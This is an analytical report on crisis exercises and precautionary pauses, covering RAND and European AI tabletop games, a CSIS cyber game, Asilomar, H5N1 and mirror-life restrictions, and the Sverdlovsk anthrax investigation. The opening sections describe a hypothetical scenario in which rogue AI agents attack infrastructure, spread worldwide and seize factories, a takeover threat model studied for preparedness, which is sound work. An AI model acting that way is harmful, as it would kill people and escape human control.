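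Much of the published evidence since then comes from the research organisation RAND. Girven says it ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios, and describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Each exercise lasts two hours and has two turns. Most of the groups play the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on security, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

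*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game scenario that RAND ran four times in 2025. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories.

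All four groups wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, and a government that had already mobilised against China would find it very hard to ask for that help.

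The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also asked for better tools to trace AI attacks, partly because the script withholds the attacker's identity in the first turn. The clash between responses is a stronger finding than this request, because it follows from the options themselves. The script also settles who was responsible after a week, which a real government might not be able to do. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that in seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to attacks on AI facilities, players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond.

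Every Robot Insurgency group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Companies own most of the systems, many of which come from abroad, and the players had no list of what to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical off-switches into products, which raised concerns about security and civil rights. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

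European officials had trouble deciding when their emergency powers should apply. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer to tell them how dangerous its model was, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

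Players in Dark Winter argued over which level of government was in charge. In the AI exercises, companies have much of the practical control and most of the knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports, citing Axios, that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI attacks critical infrastructure, and are discussing how to educate Congress after a major incident. If officials and companies rehearse separately, neither will find out whether the other would follow its plan.

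Exercises that bring officials and technology executives together don't always rehearse who would give orders in an emergency. In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss AI-driven attacks on its networks. According to the Army's account in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, it wanted to identify existing AI tools that it could adopt quickly. That is useful, but it is closer to procurement than to a crisis rehearsal.

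*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help just as much against a natural virus.

All the Robot Insurgency groups said they would need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing in place beforehand. The European officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, in which players faced a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AI that matches human abilities across the board. Players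 who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

Everyone in these exercises is on the American side, so they can show whether American officials would call Beijing but not whether Beijing would respond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game with opposing sides in which players run the United States, China and leading AI developers as they compete to build very powerful AI. Over 43 games between 2020 and 2024, the facilitators often saw international agreements emerge, and also saw players test how well those agreements held.

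On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives took part in a CSIS exercise, defending American transport networks during an imagined Taiwan crisis in 2027. An AI agent played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, it was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than the other side to win a target. The lawmakers spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated its attacks, first on ports and then on the software that schedules cargo.

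The rules alone could produce this result, which CSIS presents as a sign of how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker needs six tokens to win a target, so one that can see the defender's placement can win five targets without knowing anything about China. To find out whether the training mattered, CSIS would need to run the game again with an untrained opponent. CSIS, which runs games of this kind itself, recommends that Congress fund more of them.

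### Small groups and free decisions

These exercises have few players, and many of them have never held high office. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. In one of its four runs, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a wide range of backgrounds, which helps to produce ideas but makes the results a weaker guide to what a real cabinet would do. The biological exercises drew on a narrower group, since Inglesby helped to lead all three of the Johns Hopkins exercises and some of the same players returned.

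Players in an exercise don't face the consequences of their mistakes. Someone who recommends cutting off a city's electricity doesn't have to deal with the hospitals that lose power. That could make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. It could also make them more willing to admit that they don't know what to do, which is useful for finding gaps.

Exercises are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting decisions. If no participant knows who can order a data centre to shut down, that gap is worth fixing even if the scenario is unlikely. To learn what makes officials choose one response over another, organisers would have to run the same crisis many times and change one thing at a time. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, but that is only about five for each scenario. The Robot Insurgency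 team made small changes to its script between runs to sharpen the discussion, so its runs were not identical.

Crisis exercises can be run as controlled comparisons. Between 2018 and 2020, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues ran one nuclear crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had secret access to its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable, so they could compare teams that differed in little else. Smith and colleagues suggest the more modest step of rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those groups with the first four would give some idea of whether faster attribution changes what officials recommend.

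## Pauses and rules adopted before a biological disaster

Biologists have several times stopped or restricted a line of research before it hurt anyone. Their decisions are better evidence of how much restraint people will accept over an unproven danger than the decisions of players in a crisis exercise, because the biologists had careers and rivals to consider.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. They mostly used a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that was arguably the best understood in the world, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*. But other strains live in the human gut. The blog post *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?* quotes the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg on the fear that new genes might turn harmless microbes into causes of cancer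 or germs that drugs couldn't kill.

Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA research when scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into its hazards. The academy's president, Philip Handler, turned to Paul Berg, who had already shelved one of his own experiments after a colleague objected to it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg met seven other scientists at MIT in April 1974, and they wrote an open letter. *Science* published it on 26 July as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique. The signatories asked scientists to put off two types of experiment, which Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes as those involving animal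 tumour viruses and those making bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

Berg and colleagues wanted the pause to last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition was vague, but they also called for an international conference, which gave a rough idea of when the pause would end. Although many scientists protested, the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which it describes as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

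The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. It drew 150 scientists according to the library, or 134 according to Time, as well as lawyers and journalists. After three and a half days, the participants ended the moratorium for most experiments. They sorted experiments into classes by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and set precautions for each class, such as stricter laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait. The risk estimates were partly guesswork. Some scientists resisted any limits until the lawyers explained that a laboratory could be taken to court if its bacteria made someone ill.

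In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines, with four levels of laboratory containment. They banned a few kinds of experiment, including the release of modified organisms outdoors. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, but the guidelines didn't bind companies.

In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and MIT to stop such work for three months, a pause it later extended. A panel of residents with no part in the research heard both sides, and in January 1977 it recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines plus a few local precautions. The council enacted those recommendations in February.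 Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance does not seem to have done the industry much harm.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, helped by new evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977, and none of the others passed. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

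The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace them with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause disease. NIH also wants to reduce bureaucracy for low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026), which is open until 19 October. Institutions currently have 30 days to report a significant accident, though they must report some exposures at once. According to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026), the proposed policy would require them to report any incident in the two most secure classes of laboratory, including possible exposures, and any release that might endanger the community.

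The sliding scale was the most useful idea to come out of Asilomar. Because the rules came in grades, which a simple ban lacks, NIH could loosen them a step at a time as evidence arrived, without anyone having to declare the danger over.

### The bird flu experiments

The Asilomar rules dealt with accidents. Concern about deliberate misuse grew after scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002. As *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?* recounts, this helped prompt a National Research Council report on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to do great harm. The report led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but can't give orders.

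In 2011 the board had to consider H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams with NIH money, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the popular use of "gain-of-function" to these two projects. Broadly, the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

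In December 2011 the board advised the researchers and the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals waited while officials tried and failed to find a way to give those details only to people who needed them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured publishing everything after a delay. The board reversed itself in March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more about the benefits for tracking the virus. Its members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months.

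On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. Governments needed far more than 60 days to write rules, so the pause lasted 369 days, until 23 January 2013. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer, until the US health department finished a framework for deciding which H5N1 projects to fund.

The pause held, but it came after the two most alarming experiments. In *The Fauci factor*, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and long-standing critic of such work, argues that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. He points out that the heads of the funders, NIH and its infectious-disease institute, defended the research in a newspaper article on 30 December 2011, before either paper was out. His essay is hostile throughout, but the dates support him, and an agency that has funded an experiment is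 badly placed to judge whether it should have happened.

He is less convincing when he says that the work was useless because the next pandemic was a coronavirus, since one pandemic is a poor test of flu research. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute, had argued that nature was more likely than a laboratory to start a pandemic, and that this justified some risk to prepare for one. Settling that disagreement would require estimates of how likely a leak was and how much the experiments improved vaccines or surveillance, which are still hard to make.

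### American gain-of-function policy

In October 2014, after several laboratory accidents, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing them to pause. The government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and its advisory board recommended that officials review the most worrying projects before funding them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for such reviews. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the first few years, partly because the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it for review.

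In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on both dual-use research and pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that he also moved to cut off federal money for such work until there was a new policy, and implied that the work could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists still dispute the pandemic's origin.

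The White House science office had 120 days to write the replacement but missed the deadline, and the wait lasted 441 days. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The Congressional Research Service (2025) warned that, until the new policy appeared, it was unclear whether the older rules still covered the research that the 2024 policy would have governed.

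The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one is based on what the research might lead to. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as an agent that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and applies when the result could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such an outcome, an agency cannot fund it until an independent board finds that it falls outside the ban. The board should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

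Much of this still depends on scientists judging their own work. The lead researcher states in writing whether a project meets the definition, and the institution certifies the answer. But the board can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and people who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. A researcher whose project may have entered the banned category must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Berg and his colleagues had none of these rules in 1974 and could rely only on their reputations.

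The definition is the weak point. Funding research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is illegal, but research that "could potentially" have one can be funded after review. Scientists often can't tell which description fits before doing the experiment, and they have a strong incentive to choose the milder one.

Infectious-disease specialists interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports a similar warning from the American Society for Microbiology. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, answers in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy doesn't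 prohibit developing medicines and vaccines against biological attack. This helps work that is plainly about a vaccine more than it helps basic research, whose uses nobody knows yet.

Privately funded research remains largely outside the rules, as it was in 1976. An institution that takes any federal life-science funding must check all its research and report dangerous projects paid for by others, but the policy only encourages companies with no federal money to do the same. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational work, such as designing a new organism on a computer, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Instead, a group of officials will monitor how AI is changing biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring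 AI dangers* (2026). A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI could remove some of the knowledge barriers to making biological weapons.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept every project NIH had already flagged on hold until the review board existed and agencies had issued guidance. The board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy on 17 November without mentioning the board or the guidance, though it may have left them out. By then, any project NIH had flagged in mid-2025 and not yet released had been on hold for nearly a year and a half.

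The government could have avoided much of this by leaving the 2024 policy in force until it had a replacement. Instead, it replaced a rule that was ready to start with an open-ended pause, which left even cautious researchers uncertain.

### Mirror life

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left-handed or right-handed forms, but life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

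In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), appeared alongside a 299-page technical report. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them recall that they had started working towards a mirror cell around 2018, a goal they were now giving up.

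They reason that a mirror bacterium could escape immune systems, most antibiotics, and many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, because all of these depend largely on the shape of a microbe's molecules. It could then infect a wide range of animals and plants and spread through soil and water. It would find less to eat, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but in their view this would probably not be enough to stop it.

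WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits. The main benefit would be using mirror bacteria to make mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without bacteria. WHO estimates that no one will be able to create mirror life for at least a decade.

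Adamala and colleagues also rejected the solution that worked at Asilomar, which was to use weakened bacteria. In a passage that WHO quotes, they oppose building mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures". Weakened *E. coli* was a sensible precaution in 1975 because the natural limits on bacteria would still apply to a strain that escaped. But a mirror bacterium's built-in weakness might be the only limit on its spread, and anyone who could make a weak version could later make a strong one.

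The warning led to a long series of meetings. Slides from the US National Academies mention a discussion at a February 2025 conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, and scientists met again that year in Paris and Manchester. The academies also held their own workshop, published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). After another set of discussions, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, and leaving regulation of the underlying technologies until later. According to ECOticias, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms.

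Official bodies also moved to restrict mirror life in 2026. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could create a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July the new American policy listed mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so no federal money can go to creating them. But no binding global ban exists, and many of the restrictions apply only to public money, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by the hosts of a September conference in Singapore.

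The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) argues that people should distinguish useful research on mirror molecules from creating mirror organisms, which he considers far beyond present science. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes his argument that a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. It also reports the chemist Ratmir Derda's objection that some mirror-image sugars already occur in nature and that the human body has evolved to detect them. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers raised a different doubt, that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary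 cells.

These objections make a catastrophe seem less likely but don't rule it out. An immune system that can detect a few mirror sugars might still miss most of a mirror bacterium, and a bacterium that infects hosts poorly could still spread in lakes and soil. Another sceptic, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, compares people who issue such warnings to a firefighter who starts fires, because the alarm draws attention to their own field. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous.

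Zhu and his opponents mostly disagree about where to stop. WHO reports that some scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome. Zhu's laboratory is trying to build one, so he has more to lose than most of the people who signed the warning. Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, told *Nature* that pursuing mirror life isn't worth the risk, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. Zhu accepts that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants.

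The dispute depends largely on how hard the later steps are. If building a whole mirror cell would remain very difficult even with a working mirror ribosome, governments can let Zhu finish and set the limit at a later step. If the ribosome is the last big obstacle, it is also the last good place to stop. An article in The Straits Times proposes closer scrutiny as research combines more of the necessary parts, a scale like Asilomar's. Gérard Escher, an adviser quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few clear and narrow red lines. A scale fits the science better, but red lines are easier for a funder or customs officer to apply.

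### Whether scientists can restrain themselves

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can police their own field. The terms of the pauses show how much the answer depends on circumstances:

| Pause | Who had to stop | What stopping cost them | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Months of delay to promising work | After an international conference |
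| H5N1, 2012 | The laboratories of 39 scientists | Follow-up work, with the main experiments already done | After 60 days, then when governments had rules |
| US funding, 2014 and 2025 | Anyone using federal grants for the work | The grant, if they refused | When the government had a new policy |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet able to build one | A long-term ambition | On compelling evidence of safety |

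The voluntary pauses were short or covered work that was still far off. The longer ones relied on control of grant funding, which scientists could not easily replace. Mirror life may be the hardest case, because it is difficult to get compelling evidence that a mirror organism is safe without making one. Researchers can test how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, but those tests would provide only part of the evidence.

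Critics of Asilomar object that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, along with most social and ethical questions, such as whether to alter human genes. Scholars of science and society such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut argue that the scientists in this way reduced a public question to one of laboratory safety, on which they were the experts. Leaving out weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to come into force without any means of verification and the Soviet Union was secretly starting to apply the new genetics to weapons.

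The critics also point out that agreement was easy in 1974 because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public funding, and no company was yet selling a product made this way. Compliance weakened once laboratories were competing. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it for use. The researchers later said they had destroyed the results and started again.

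The remaining complaint is that many participants wanted to show they could manage the risks so that Congress wouldn't step in. They succeeded, so American companies never came under a general law on recombinant DNA research.

Berg and other defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. A few days were barely enough to settle laboratory precautions, and if participants had also debated weapons or human heredity, they might not have agreed on any rules to follow the moratorium. The meeting wasn't secret either, since journalists attended, and the residents of Cambridge were able to reopen the whole question a year later. The organisers of the 2025 anniversary conference accepted part of the criticism. They invited people from well outside biology and put weapons, artificial intelligence and mirror life on the programme. The correction was fair, but a wider agenda also makes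 it harder to agree on rules as definite as those of 1975.

The defenders are right that a selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad. The threat of legislation may even have made self-regulation work, since scientists had something to lose if they were careless. But in that case Asilomar is weak support for leaving scientists alone, because it suggests that they restrain themselves best when a legislature is visibly considering restrictions.

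Defenders also point to the safety record. Nobody has traced a public-health disaster to the enormous number of recombinant DNA experiments scientists have done. This could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never very large. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think it had been a mistake. The uneventful record after NIH relaxed its rules suggests that most of the early precautions were unnecessary, but the people at Asilomar couldn't have known that, and finding out was worth a delay of a few months.

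*Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?* argues that governments almost never agree on international rules until something has gone badly wrong. These pauses partly contradict this, because scientists and funders acted on warnings alone. But none of the four cases has produced a binding international rule, which supports the argument as it applies to treaties.

Berg thought that timing mattered most. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he argued that scientists at public institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. The leading AI developers are already companies that pay for most of their own research, so no public agency can make them pause by withholding a grant.

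## Biological accidents, secret programmes and attacks

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after biologists at Asilomar agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty but secretly broke it from the start. In 1979 an accident in the Soviet programme killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders needed more than a decade to prove what had happened, partly because the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

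### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring microbes and toxins without a peaceful purpose, along with equipment for using them as weapons. It does not list forbidden microbes. A country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, so whether it is breaking the treaty depends on how much it has and what it intends to do with it.

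Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to check because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a factory can grow a large stock from one vial within weeks. The Soviet Union also refused inspections on its territory. The United States didn't insist on them, because President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) quotes his view that such weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences. If they were of little use in war, a country that cheated would gain little from them. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

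In the 1990s the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. Countries would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits, and allow investigations of suspicious sites. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. Visitors under the protocol might have asked about that kind of project.

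The American concern about cheats had some basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers than the protocol offered, yet they needed four years to make the government admit to an offensive biological weapons programme. They succeeded partly by finding that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Inspectors who can check official statements against records such as import data may catch a lie even if they never find the weapon.

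Members didn't seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and makes every decision by consensus. According to the United Nations (2026), its mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures". In August 2026 the US delegation questioned wording on such measures. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions.

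By the end of that session, diplomats had agreed 93.5 percent of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the remaining text includes disputes over who may pay for the new arrangements and whether future bodies must also decide by consensus, and everything agreed so far lapses if members reject the whole text. Members have one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process could implode.

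Even if countries agreed on the draft, it wouldn't introduce inspections. It would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for helping poorer countries with biology, and would list possible topics for further discussions of verification. That is modest progress for four years of negotiation. CBW Events argues that the convention has nonetheless helped to keep biological weapons from becoming widespread. It may well have, though its influence is hard to separate from that of the military drawbacks Nixon described.

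### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow and was closed to most foreigners. Compound 19, a military microbiology site, stood on its southern side. From 4 April 1979, people living and working south of the compound developed fevers, coughs and difficulty breathing, and many died within days.

Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals and doesn't normally spread between people, but its spores can survive for decades. A commission that included a Soviet deputy health minister ran the response. Medical teams disinfected homes, firefighters washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and police shot stray dogs. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, which officials seized at roadblocks and burned. From mid-April, clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 adults they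 considered eligible.

The official explanation, that people had eaten or handled meat from infected animals, misled foreigners and also directed help to the wrong people. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, although the people at risk were those who had been downwind of the compound. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists the known dates of illness, and at least 27 of the people who died fell ill after 11 April. Giving antibiotics to everyone downwind might have saved some of them.

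News reached the West slowly. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that in October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published a vague report of a germ accident. That month the CIA noted rumours of 40 to 60 deaths but judged the evidence too weak to blame a weapons site. After more reports early in 1980, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

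American agencies concluded that spores had escaped into the air and that some later victims had caught anthrax from contaminated meat. They included meat as a source because deaths had continued for nearly two months, while according to textbooks, people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about a week. The Soviet government called the accusation a lie meant to fuel the arms race.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was doubtful because most of it was second-hand, and because cases had kept appearing over a long period, which contaminated meat in people's refrigerators would explain better than a cloud that passed in a day. An American physicist who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of attacking people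 in Southeast Asia with a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that was later discredited.

In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with autopsy material and a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 of them supposedly from eating meat. Meselson called their explanation plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview he gave at 94, he says he had no strong belief either way and always thought someone needed to visit the city. He had been asking to go for years, but his testimony supported the Soviet explanation more strongly than he remembers.

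### How Meselson's team found the source

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a Soviet biological weapons site. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May he said publicly that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted that military work was the cause.

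He gave no details, and within months the head of his own committee on biological disarmament was expressing doubts. Meselson's team, which first reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993, therefore still had something to prove. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers pieced the outbreak together from other sources:

| Source | What it provided |
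|---|---|
| A government list for compensating families, drawn from KGB records | Names and addresses of 68 people who had died |
| Interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors | Where people worked and where they were in early April |
| Gravestones in a separate part of a cemetery | A check on the names and dates |
| Pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies | Diagnoses and dates of illness |
| Veterinary reports from villages | When and where livestock died |
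| Airport weather reports archived in the United States | Wind speed and direction every three hours |

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who was married to Meselson, directed the interviews. Her questions about workplaces were decisive. The team mapped where each of 66 patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April, placing most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners and night workers at home. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

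Five patients who lived and usually worked elsewhere helped to establish the date of exposure. They had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 am on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores in the daytime, on that Monday or later. The first recorded patient fell ill on Wednesday 4 April.

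The researchers then found that, between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April, when it came from the north from before dawn until the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the weather reports showed wind from that direction. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the farthest about 50 km from the compound.

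The long delay before some people fell ill, which had originally led Meselson to take the meat story seriously, still had to be explained. Older experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can sit in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, which resolved the problem. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the longest delay before a fatal illness was 43 days, well within the range seen in the monkeys.

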